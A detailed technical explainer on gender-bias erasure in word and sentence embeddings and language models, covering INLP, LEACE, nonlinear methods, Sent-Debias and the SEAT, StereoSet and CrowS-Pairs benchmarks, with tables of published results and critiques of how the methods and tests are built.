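Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, can remove more than one direction. The user first trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. The classifier computes w·h + b for each vector h and predicts "female" if the result is positive, so w is the direction it relies on. INLP then subtracts each vector's component along w, which projects the vectors onto the nullspace of w (the set of vectors for which w·h is zero). It trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the process until the classifiers do no better than chance. In the four-word example, a classifier trained after the first removal would use the second coordinate, so INLP would remove that too.

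INLP can take many rounds, and each one deletes at least one dimension. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP in *LEACE* to remove part-of-speech information, which has 18 classes, from BERT. After 20 rounds it had deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. When they used INLP to remove gender from BERT, a small edit didn't bring the classifier's accuracy close to chance either.

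INLP is slow because the direction that best separates two groups usually differs from the line joining their means. A classifier gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each group, which tilts its weight vector w away from that line. Subtracting the component along w then leaves some of the difference between the means, and the next classifier can use it.

### When linear classifiers can only guess

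Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups' mean vectors differ. Beating a constant guess here means achieving a lower value of the loss that training minimises, such as cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier for giving the right answer a low probability.

The first half of the proof assumes that the vectors for men and women have the same mean. A linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's mean, so both groups have the same average score. Because cross-entropy is convex, the average loss over a group's scores is never lower than the loss at their average. The classifier would therefore do at least as well by giving every vector the shared average score, so no linear classifier can have a lower loss than the best constant guess.

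For the second half, suppose that no linear classifier beats the constant guess. Take the classifier whose weights are all zero, which gives everyone the same probability p of being a woman, where p is the proportion of women in the data. If a small change to the weights could lower the loss, the changed classifier would beat the constant guess. The gradient of the loss must therefore be zero. With two groups it works out as:

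gradient = p (μ − μ_F)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors and μ_F is the mean for women. Because p isn't zero, μ_F must equal μ, and so must the mean for men.

With two groups, it is therefore enough to remove one direction, the difference δ between the group means. Hard debias removes the direction in which words like "he" and "she" differ, which need not match the δ of the vectors a user wants to protect. In the four-word example, the group means after hard debias are (0, 0.55, 0) and (0, −0.55, 0), so the remaining δ points along the second coordinate.

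### Why the best projection is oblique

Many edits make the means equal, including setting every vector to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least, measured by the mean squared distance they move. Its formula is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula first subtracts the overall mean μ from the vector x. It then multiplies the result by W, a "whitening" matrix that rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the part that lies along the whitened differences between group means, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Finally, the formula subtracts the result from the original x.

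For two groups, and a covariance matrix Σ that has an inverse, this simplifies to:

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

The part in square brackets is a single number, so LEACE moves every vector along δ. An ordinary orthogonal projection does too, but its number is δᵀ(x − μ) / δᵀδ. With LEACE, how far each vector moves also depends on the correlations between coordinates.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the gain with four points in two groups, coded 1 and −1. The first coordinate is 1 or −1, independent of the group. The second is the first coordinate plus the group's code. One group therefore has points at (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ is vertical.

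An orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the others in place, for a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with the first, which moves all four points by 1, for a mean squared distance of 1. Both edits erase the group completely, but LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that came from the first. The LEACE projection is oblique because the points move vertically onto a sloping line, not at right angles to it.

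### Gender in BERT's sentence vectors

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short online biographies labelled with the subject's gender and profession. They applied it only to BERT's final CLS vectors, although LEACE can also run layer by layer inside a network. Removing one direction reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to chance.

They then measured how this affected a classifier that predicts professions. For each profession, they calculated the gap between the shares of women and men it classified correctly, then combined the gaps across professions into a root mean square. The root mean square fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its percentage of women dropped from 0.867 to 0.392.

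However, when they refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158, most of the way back to its original value. The theorem allows this because LEACE gives women and men the same mean over the whole dataset, but female and male surgeons can still have different means, and a new classifier can learn from that difference. An organisation that erases gender and then trains its own classifier on the result would be in the refitted case, where the gap was larger.

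### What nonlinear classifiers can still find

In the four-word example, also removing the second coordinate leaves only the third, which is 0.3 for "nurse", −0.3 for "receptionist", 0.1 for "captain" and −0.1 for "rookie". Both groups now have a mean of zero, so linear erasure has succeeded. But the female-leaning words lie further from zero, so a classifier that uses distance from zero will sort all four correctly.

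Even a linear rule gets three of the four words right here, by calling a word female if its value is above 0.2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers average scores and convex losses, not the share of correct answers with a cut-off.

The same thing happens in real models on a large scale. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, applied LEACE to Bias in Bios vectors from the middle layer of each of 13 language models, then trained a small neural network to predict gender. Its average accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. For Llama-3.2-3B it was 88.9%. They point out that LEACE equalises the two groups' means but not their covariances, which describe how widely each group spreads and in which directions. Removing the two directions in which the covariances differed most lowered the average accuracy only to 68.7%, so much of the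 remaining information must take a more complicated form.

### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

Nonlinear methods try to remove these traces too, but they have no equivalent of the equal-means theorem to show when the removal is complete. Belrose and colleagues note that methods designed to block one family of nonlinear classifiers have worked poorly against others. They conjecture that blocking all nonlinear classifiers without ruining the vectors is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

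Obliviator (Akbari et al., 2025) became the standard for comparison. It repeatedly trains an encoder to reduce the statistical dependence between the vectors and gender, including nonlinear dependence, while preserving other information. One version uses profession labels to decide what to preserve. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) found that Obliviator could reduce the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT vectors to about 56%, which is roughly chance. The accuracy of predicting profession was then only 56% for the version without profession labels and 61% for the version with them.

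Their own method trains an encoder to compress each vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the gender label, so z doesn't need to contain gender. A penalty also discourages any dependence between z and gender. The method uses no profession labels. The table compares profession accuracy at about the same level of gender leakage.

| Model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
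|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, takes a different approach. The method predicts the gender behind each vector, then reshapes the predicted-male and predicted-female vectors separately until both follow the same bell-shaped distribution. If the two distributions match, no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. In practice the gender predictor makes mistakes, and it sends some vectors through the wrong transformation. Saillenfest reports that gender probes fell to about chance, and compares the effect on profession classifiers with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM:

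| BERT vectors, Bias in Bios | Profession accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 0.164 |
| FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 |
| KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 |
| MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 |

The methods that lost more accuracy also left smaller gaps, so MUtE is a different compromise rather than a clear improvement. Saillenfest also applied it to GloVe, and the results show how much an embedding has to change before words that share a stereotype stop clustering. The edited embedding matched human similarity ratings as well as the original did (0.71 against 0.70), but only 19% of the words that had been among the nearest 1% to a given word were still among them.

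Avitan and colleagues report the smallest loss of profession accuracy. Their method, MANCE, trains a small neural network to predict gender and nudges each vector in the direction that most weakens the prediction. It allows only movements along which similar, unedited vectors naturally vary, which is meant to protect other information. It runs for 60 rounds and retrains the network every eight. The strongest version, MANCE++, begins with LEACE and the covariance step. It brought gender accuracy to chance in 12 of the 13 models without losing more than 5 percentage points of profession accuracy, and the average loss was 1.4 points. Obliviator reached chance in none of the models under the same limit. With a limit of 1 point, MANCE++ reached chance in only three.

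All these figures for Obliviator come from the developers of rival methods. The MANCE results are also probably too good, because Avitan and colleagues picked the round with the lowest leakage for each iterative method using the same test data that they report. Their probe can also miss gender information that remains. For Gemma-3-12B, it scored exactly at chance after LEACE but 60.6% after LEACE and the covariance step together. The covariance step only deletes information, so gender must already have been recoverable when the probe scored at chance.

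If profession accuracy has barely changed, that is a more basic reason to doubt that gender is gone. A vector that shows a biography belongs to a nurse also shows that the subject is probably a woman. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee of perfect erasure assumes everything else in the vector is independent of gender. Where it isn't, they note, no method can both erase gender completely and keep all of the rest. In Bias in Bios, removing all gender information from a vector would therefore also remove some information about profession.

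## How is the method applied to whole sentences?

Hard debias needs a list of the words that should keep their gender, which is feasible because a vocabulary is finite. But the number of possible sentences is unlimited, and a model such as BERT computes a new vector for each one, so nobody can list in advance all the sentences that should keep their gender.

*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem with Sent-Debias, which some later papers call SentenceDebias. The method finds a gender direction from pairs of sentences that differ in a gendered word, then subtracts the component along that direction from every sentence vector. It does not change the model's weights. Liang and colleagues considered retraining impractical because training a model like BERT takes several weeks on hundreds of machines, while retraining word2vec or GloVe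 takes a few hours at most on one machine.

### From word pairs to sentence pairs

The first step is to choose word pairs. Liang and colleagues used the same ten as Bolukbasi and colleagues, including man–woman, his–her and John–Mary.

The next step puts these words into sentences. The easy way would be to use bland templates like those in SEAT, such as "This is…" or "I am a…". Liang and colleagues instead searched real text for sentences that already contained one of the words, then made a copy of each with the word's partner in its place. For example, a line from the television series *Friends* about "the man I love" gets a twin about "the woman I love". They drew on five sources:

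| Source | Kind of text | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (first 10%) | Wikipedia articles | 24.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Written film reviews | 19.2 |
| POM | Spoken reviews on video | 16.0 |
| Reddit | Posts on politics, electronics and relationships | 13.6 |
| MELD | Dialogue from *Friends* | 8.1 |

Variety in the sentence pairs matters because the method assumes that a single gender subspace applies to all sentences. The difference between "The boy is coding" and "The girl is coding" should point in the same direction as the difference between a sentence about boys at a playground and the same sentence about girls. If so, combining many pairs cancels out what is peculiar to each.

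Using natural text has two side effects. Common words appear in more sentences than rare ones, so "he" and "she" influence the result far more than "guy" and "gal". The swaps can also produce bad grammar. The list pairs "her" with "his" and has no entry for "him", so swapping the last word of "I saw her" would give "I saw his".

### A problem in the printed formula

The third step passes all the sentences through the model and applies PCA to the resulting vectors. For BERT, Liang and colleagues used the pooler's output as the sentence vector. Let mᵢ and fᵢ be the vectors for the male and female versions of sentence i, and let μ_M and μ_F be the averages of all the male and all the female vectors. With two groups, the paper's formula for the gender subspace V is:

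V = the first k principal components of all the vectors mᵢ − μ_M and fᵢ − μ_F

The user chooses k, the number of directions to keep. A problem with this formula is that it subtracts each gender's mean before PCA, so PCA cannot find the average difference between male and female sentences. Hard debias avoids this by subtracting each pair's own mean, which keeps the difference between the two words.

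Suppose sentence vectors have only two coordinates, with gender in the first and topic in the second:

| Sentence | Original vector | Minus its gender's mean | Minus its pair's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review with "she" | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) |
| Same review with "he" | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Political post with "she" | (1, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, 0) |
| Same post with "he" | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (−1, 0) |

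Subtracting each pair's mean leaves vectors that vary only in the first coordinate, so PCA finds the gender direction, (1, 0). If we subtract each gender's mean instead, the vectors vary only in the second coordinate, and PCA finds the topic direction, (0, 1). Projecting out that direction would remove the topic and leave gender unchanged.

The same thing happens in general. Let tᵢ be the midpoint of pair i and dᵢ = mᵢ − fᵢ its difference, and let d̄ be the average difference. PCA picks the top eigenvectors of a matrix that depends on what was subtracted:

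- Each gender's mean: Cov(t) + ¼ Cov(d)
- Each pair's mean: ¼ Cov(d) + ¼ d̄d̄ᵀ
- One mean for all the sentences: Cov(t) + ¼ Cov(d) + ¼ d̄d̄ᵀ

Cov(t), the covariance of the midpoints, captures how the sentences differ in topic, length and everything else unrelated to the swap. Cov(d) captures how the gender difference varies from pair to pair. The average gender difference enters only through d̄d̄ᵀ, which is missing from the first matrix. But d̄ is also the difference between the two group means, and Belrose and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if this difference is removed.

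Standard PCA software produces the third matrix from raw sentence vectors. This matrix contains the gender difference, but its first principal component will usually reflect topic or length, because different sentences differ from each other much more than the "he" and "she" versions of the same sentence do.

A direction found with the printed formula could still overlap with gender by accident, since the direction in which sentences vary most isn't necessarily at right angles to d̄. Subtracting it might lower a bias score somewhat, so a lower score doesn't show that the direction was correct.

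### What the available implementations do

For single words, the software packages WEFE (which measures and reduces bias in word embeddings) and Responsibly follow the original method by subtracting each pair's centre before PCA.

Accounts of Sent-Debias are less consistent. *How Far Can It Go?* (2023), a paper on gender bias in text classification, reprints the formula that includes the gender means. *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) cites Liang and colleagues for a different procedure, PCA on the differences between gender-swapped inputs. This procedure keeps the average gender difference unless the software subtracts it before running PCA.

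The README of *sent debias* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the code that accompanies the paper, lists commands for fine-tuning and testing BERT with and without debiasing. It doesn't explain how the code centres the vectors. Anyone reusing the method should check that the routine that computes the subspace centres each sentence pair on its own mean.

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, built on that code, so their study tests the method but is not an independent reimplementation. They describe applying PCA to the vectors of the swapped sentences but do not mention centring. They also changed the inputs, taking sentences from 2.5% of English Wikipedia, using a list of 57 gender pairs that included him–her, and representing each sentence by the average of BERT's final token vectors instead of the pooler's output.

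The more recent package *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) departs further from the original. Its Sent-Debias class takes a model, a list of word pairs and the number of components, but no text corpus. The example provided estimates a single direction from he–she, his–hers and monk–nun. Used this way, the class omits the natural sentences that Liang and colleagues regarded as the core of the method. Two implementations called Sent-Debias can therefore remove quite different directions from the same model.

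### Every sentence loses its gender component

The last step subtracts each sentence vector's component in the gender subspace, as hard debias does for neutral words. Liang and colleagues left out the equalising step, which in hard debias makes neutral words equally similar to "man" and "woman". Equalising sentences would require matching every possible sentence containing "man" with its counterpart containing "woman", and there are infinitely many. Liang and colleagues argue that the sentence vectors are still free of bias because they are at right angles to the gender subspace. This is true only if bias means having a component in that subspace. The tests on hard-debiased words showed that gender information can remain in other directions.

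Liang and colleagues also subtracted the component from every sentence, although they say a method should ideally change only neutral ones. "She gave birth to me" is about a woman, and its vector should reflect that. But a word list can't separate such sentences from neutral ones. A sentence may contain "she" and still express a stereotype that a user wants to remove, or it may imply someone's sex without using any listed word. They warn that changing every sentence could harm performance on datasets with many sentences that are rightly gendered.

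Sent-Debias projects every sentence, so it is closer to Dev and Phillips's method, which projects every word, than to hard debias. If the gender direction is estimated well, "He is here" and "She is here" end up with nearly the same vector.

### The original results on bias

Liang and colleagues evaluated the method with six SEAT tests on the smaller version of BERT. The average absolute effect size fell by a modest 28%, from 0.354 to 0.256, but results varied widely between tests. In the table, "names" marks tests that use first names to represent men and women, and "terms" marks tests that use words such as "he" and "she".

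| SEAT test | Before | After | Change in distance from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career–family, names | 0.477 | −0.096 | −0.381 |
| Career–family, terms | 0.108 | −0.437 | +0.329 |
| Maths–arts, terms | 0.253 | 0.194 | −0.059 |
| Maths–arts, names | 0.254 | 0.194 | −0.060 |
| Science–arts, terms | 0.399 | −0.075 | −0.324 |
| Science–arts, names | 0.636 | 0.540 | −0.096 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.354 | 0.256 | −0.098 |

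Two tests account for more than all of the net improvement. Three others barely changed, including the one with the largest initial effect. The career–family test with terms got worse. Its effect was initially close to zero, but it reversed and became four times as large, so male terms now leaned towards family and female terms towards career. The method nearly eliminated the effect in the other career–family test, even though both measure the same stereotype.

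The reversed effect may reflect only a tiny difference. SEAT calculates effect size by dividing the difference in mean scores by the spread of the scores, and that spread can shrink too when Sent-Debias removes most of what distinguishes male from female sentences.

The paper also gives results for ELMo, an older model that produces contextual embeddings with a recurrent network, and for three copies of BERT fine-tuned on different tasks. SST-2 asks whether a film review is positive, CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Averaging the absolute values of the published scores for each model gives:

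| Model | Average before | Average after | Tests that moved away from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, not fine-tuned | 0.354 | 0.256 | 1 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 3 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA | 0.181 | 0.218 | 4 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on QNLI | 0.365 | 0.322 | 2 of 6 |
| ELMo | 0.345 | 0.333 | 2 of 6 |

Of the 30 scores, 18 moved closer to zero and 12 moved away, so the claim that the method reduces bias on most tests is correct, but only by a small margin. The average rose for the CoLA model. In the QNLI model, the score on the science–arts test with terms went from −0.087 to 0.716, a larger effect than any in the original BERT.

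The README of *sent debias* gives commands that fine-tune one copy of BERT with debiasing on and another with it off, then test each separately. If the published fine-tuned results came from those commands, they compare two separately trained models rather than one model before and after the subtraction, so some of the changes could reflect differences between the training runs.

Fine-tuning alone also changed the scores. The model fine-tuned on CoLA averaged 0.181 without debiasing, lower than the 0.256 for the original BERT after Sent-Debias. But fine-tuning on SST-2 raised the maths–arts score with names from 0.254 to 1.153, so fine-tuning does not reliably reduce bias, as Liang and colleagues point out. When discussing this effect, they give BERT's score on one maths–arts test as 0.542, but their table lists it as 0.253, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

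### Is it enough to debias the words?

An alternative is to debias the vector of each word in a sentence and average the results. Liang and colleagues tried this and got an average effect size of 0.861 with BERT's word vectors and 0.565 with FastText's, both higher than the 0.354 of unmodified BERT. They conclude that a sentence can be biased even if its words have been debiased.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of debiasing the word vectors from the effect of averaging them instead of using BERT's pooler output. The averaged vectors differ from the pooler output even before debiasing, and the paper gives no score for averaging the untreated vectors, so debiasing the words may have helped a little, done nothing or made things worse. The score of 0.861 shows that the combination performs badly on SEAT, but not that the word-level projection is the cause.

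A fairer comparison keeps the sentence vectors the same and changes only the sentences that define the gender direction. With simple templates instead of natural text, the average was 0.298, so templates account for more than half of the total improvement and natural sentences for the rest. The extra gain from natural sentences is somewhat more convincing than its size suggests, because the sentences in SEAT are also simple templates, which should have favoured a direction estimated from similar ones.

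### Do more and varied sentences help?

Liang and colleagues tested their argument for using natural text in two further experiments, both on fine-tuned versions of BERT. In the first, they varied the number of sentences by dividing 13,750 templates from WikiText-2 into five equal parts and estimating the gender subspace from every possible combination of parts. They measured the average SEAT effect each time. As they used more templates, the effect fell for the SST-2 model, while for the QNLI model it fell at first and soon levelled off. The results also varied less between combinations when they used more templates.

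The second experiment kept the number of templates at 1,080 but drew them from one, two, three or all four of WikiText-2, Reddit, the film reviews and the spoken reviews. Average effects were lower with more sources, and for the QNLI model they were also more stable. The appendix reports the same two trends for the CoLA model, although in the main results that model's average effect was higher after debiasing than before.

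The falling averages support using many varied sentences. The growing stability is weaker evidence because the design partly guarantees it. Any two combinations of four parts out of five share three parts, so they should give similar results, and there is only one way to use all five. The sources overlap in the same way. Measuring stability properly would require separate samples of each size that share no sentences.

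Liang and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the average vectors for sentences about various concepts. Before debiasing, "science" and "technology" were closer to "man", and "literature" and "art" were closer to "woman". After debiasing, the concepts were at more equal distances from both. The plot is only an illustration, because t-SNE does not preserve distances faithfully when it reduces many dimensions to two.

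### What the subtraction costs

To see whether debiasing damages the vectors, Liang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them for each task. The table shows the scores (higher is better). The researchers did not run QNLI with ELMo.

| Model and task | Original | Debiased | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.7 | 89.1 | −3.6 |
| BERT, CoLA | 57.6 | 55.4 | −2.2 |
| BERT, QNLI | 91.3 | 90.6 | −0.7 |
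| ELMo, SST-2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | +0.4 |
| ELMo, CoLA | 39.1 | 37.1 | −2.0 |

They describe the losses as small, which is fair for QNLI but less so for SST-2, where the share of reviews the classifier gets wrong rises from 7.3% to 10.9%, an increase of about half. If the removed direction held only gender, removing it should have little effect on classifying whether someone liked a film.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the sentiment labels correlate with gender, so some loss is expected. For CoLA, they suggest that the subtraction may create a mismatch between a pronoun and the rest of its sentence. The losses may also occur because the subspace contains more than gender. If the code follows the printed formula, the method would remove the main ways in which sentences differ, and in a model fine-tuned on film reviews these probably include sentiment.

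ELMo's results are not directly comparable with BERT's because the procedure differed. ELMo produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each word. Liang and colleagues averaged these vectors over a sentence to estimate the gender direction, but removed that direction from each word's vector separately. Another recurrent network then combined the resulting vectors into one for the classifier. This network could learn to compensate for the missing direction, which may be why accuracy on SST-2 did not fall.

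### A new subspace after every fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes BERT's weights, which changes its sentence vectors. A gender direction estimated beforehand may no longer match gender in the fine-tuned model, so subtracting it could remove the wrong information. Liang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned BERT first, then passed the sentence pairs through the fine-tuned model and estimated the gender subspace again for each task. ELMo's weights stayed fixed across tasks, so one estimate was enough.

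Estimating the bias subspace takes much less compute than training, since it only requires running the sentence pairs through the model once and applying PCA. But a supplier can't debias a model once and hand it on. Each organisation that fine-tunes the model has to repeat the estimate and test the result, and further training on biased data can bring stereotypes back. Liang and colleagues left open whether a method could remain valid through fine-tuning, or update its subspace efficiently as the model changes.

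## Do independent tests find that sentence-level projection reduces bias?

Independent tests mostly find that sentence-level projection lowers scores on bias benchmarks. Meade and colleagues applied Sent-Debias to four models and measured gender bias with three tests, and 10 of the 12 scores moved closer to their ideal value. It is harder to establish whether the models became less biased, because the tests are flawed and better scores don't reliably predict how biased a finished system's decisions will be.

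### How StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs work

SEAT, one of the three tests, compares sentence vectors. The other two, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, compare the probabilities a model gives to words, so the projection has to act on the final token vectors from which the model predicts words.

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) asked US crowd workers to write a sentence with a blank and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (an anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). In half the items, the options are instead whole sentences that might follow a given sentence. Five other workers classified the options, and the researchers kept the 83% of items on which at least three agreed. The dataset has 16,995 items, about 2,000 on gender and the rest on professions, race and religion.

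The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. Its ideal value is 50%. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one, ideally 100%. Nadeem and colleagues combine the two:

combined score = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50

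A perfect model gets 100, a model that always picks the stereotype gets 0, and one that picks at random gets 50.

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, also written by US crowd workers. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify a group. In one pair, the first sentence says that people who live in trailers are alcoholics, and the second says the same of people who live in mansions. The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including gender, and the ideal score is again 50%.

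There are two ways to score a pair such as "John completed his PhD in machine learning" and "Mary completed her PhD in machine learning". The first compares the probabilities of the words that differ, but Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) point out in *Debiasing isn't enough!* that "John" might get a higher probability simply because the name is common in the training text. The second, used in the original CrowS-Pairs method, avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of the shared words, such as "PhD", given each name.

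Meade and colleagues used the first way for both datasets, citing doubts about the original method's reliability. Their CrowS-Pairs scores can therefore reflect word frequency. If a projection removed all gender information from the vectors, the model would always choose whichever of "he" and "she" is more common overall. The score would then be the share of pairs in which that word fits the stereotype.

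### The scores on four models

Meade and colleagues tested BERT, its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-2, an early generative model. The table gives their gender results for Sent-Debias and INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier to predict gender and removes the direction the classifier uses. The SEAT values are average absolute effect sizes (ideally 0), and the other values are stereotype scores (ideally 50%).

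| Test | Model | Original | Sent-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | BERT | 0.620 | 0.434 | 0.204 |
| SEAT | ALBERT | 0.623 | 0.352 | 0.345 |
| SEAT | RoBERTa | 0.940 | 0.846 | 0.823 |
| SEAT | GPT-2 | 0.113 | 0.251 | 0.119 |
| StereoSet | BERT | 60.3% | 59.4% | 57.3% |
| StereoSet | ALBERT | 59.9% | 58.4% | 58.1% |
| StereoSet | RoBERTa | 66.3% | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| StereoSet | GPT-2 | 62.7% | 56.1% | 60.2% |
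| CrowS-Pairs | BERT | 57.3% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | ALBERT | 48.1% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | RoBERTa | 60.2% | 52.1% | 55.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2 | 56.9% | 56.1% | 53.4% |

Sent-Debias lowered BERT's average SEAT score by 30%, close to the 28% that Liang and colleagues had reported, and the pattern across the six tests was also similar. The score on the career–family test with terms such as "he" and "she" changed sign, from 0.090 to −0.298, and the score on a maths–arts test moved from −0.124 to −0.626.

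The two studies differ more in their starting scores than in how much debiasing improved them. On the same six tests, unmodified BERT averaged 0.354 in the original study and 0.620 in the study by Meade and colleagues, probably because they averaged the token vectors instead of using the pooler's output. The choice of sentence vector seems to affect SEAT scores more than debiasing does.

For GPT-2, SEAT showed no statistically significant bias even before debiasing, while StereoSet gave the same model a stereotype score well above 50%. Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt SEAT.

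Several of the other changes involve few test items. StereoSet's test set has roughly 770 fill-in-the-blank items on gender, so BERT's fall of 0.9 points amounts to about seven items. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, so BERT's fall of 5 points means that its preference switched in a net 13 of them. Meade and colleagues warn against drawing many conclusions from either dataset alone, partly because retraining the same model from scratch can change its score.

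They judged a different method, Self-Debias, the strongest overall. It gives the model a prompt such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender", identifies which words become more likely, and lowers their probability in normal use. But its advantage comes mainly from race and religion. Sent-Debias matched or beat it in seven of the eight gender comparisons in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and was 0.03 points worse in the other, which used BERT. Sent-Debias was less dependable on race, where it slightly raised BERT's bias scores on both datasets.

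### Less biased, or just worse at language?

A model that chose at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%. Debiasing can therefore appear to work when it has only damaged the model, so Meade and colleagues also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For BERT, they used a version adapted to guessing hidden words.

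| Model | Original | Sent-Debias | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 | 30.2 | 65.5 | 42.5 |

Sent-Debias left BERT's language modelling intact, so damage to the model does not explain the modest improvements in its bias scores. INLP did more harm to language modelling, which is unsurprising after 80 rounds of projection.

Sent-Debias produced its largest StereoSet improvement, 6.6 points, on GPT-2, but it also doubled the model's perplexity. The direction it removed probably encoded much more than gender.

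Random guessing alone doesn't easily explain the improvement, though. GPT-2's language modelling score fell from 91.0% to 87.4%. If random guessing caused that drop, about 9% of the model's choices would have had to become random, which would lower the stereotype score by only about 1 point. This estimate is rough, since damage to the model might make its choice between "soft" and "determined" more random long before it makes "fish" look plausible. StereoSet's combined score doesn't settle the matter, because when calculated from these figures it rises from 68.0 to 76.9 even though the model's perplexity has doubled.

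Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the debiased models on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. With Sent-Debias, BERT's average score rose from 77.7 to 77.8 and GPT-2's fell from 73.0 to 72.6. On film reviews, BERT lost only 0.3 points, compared with 3.6 in the original Sent-Debias study. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lets a model relearn useful information that debiasing removed.

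GLUE may be too lenient a test of how debiasing affects performance. In *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023) argue that debiasing mostly affects sentences with gendered or stereotyped words, and that a standard benchmark may contain few of them. They compared performance on data containing such words and found the usual evaluation underestimated the effect of debiasing on every task they tried.

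### Faulty items and a missing control

In 2021, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, by Blodgett and colleagues, listed pitfalls in fairness benchmarks and raised concerns about how StereoSet and others were built. This prompted Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues to read all 242 gender items in the development set of StereoSet's two-sentence test, as they report in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*.

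Some items had nothing to do with gender. In one, a grandfather asks his grandchild over to the computer, and the age stereotype is that he needs help sending an email. Another concerns people who listen to metal music and mentions no protected group. The researchers removed such items and corrected the spelling and grammar in the rest.

StereoSet's scoring has problems that cleaning the dataset can't fix. BERT estimates how likely a second sentence is to follow the first. After "My mother came into the house", it gave "She started cooking and cleaning" a probability of 0.99998 and a sentence about drinking beer and playing pool 0.99995. StereoSet counts this item as fully stereotyped, although the probabilities differ by only 0.00003.

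Dawkins and colleagues consider the lack of a gender-swapped control the main flaw. One sentence can be more probable than another because it is shorter, better written or less unusual. To separate this from gender, they paired every item with a version about the other gender. The probabilities for one such pair were:

| First sentence | Second: likes to bake all day | Second: wanted to earn another degree |
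|---|---|---|
| My mother was wearing a polka dot dress. | 0.9986 | 0.0253 |
| My father was wearing polka dot pants. | 0.9930 | 0.9888 |

BERT accepts that either parent bakes, but only the father plausibly goes back to school. For each pair, Dawkins and colleagues calculate:

s = [p(stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype)] for the original + [p(stereotype) − p(anti-stereotype)] for the swapped version

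Swapping the gender also swaps the labels, so for the father, studying is the stereotype and baking is the anti-stereotype. The mother contributes 0.9733 and the father −0.0042, giving s = 0.969. This pair isn't a perfect control because the swap also changed the dress to pants.

In another item, the first sentence is about males, and the options are that they are aggressive or that they cry a lot. BERT gives "aggressive" the higher probability, which StereoSet would count as a stereotype. But BERT does the same when the sentence is about females, and s is only 0.006.

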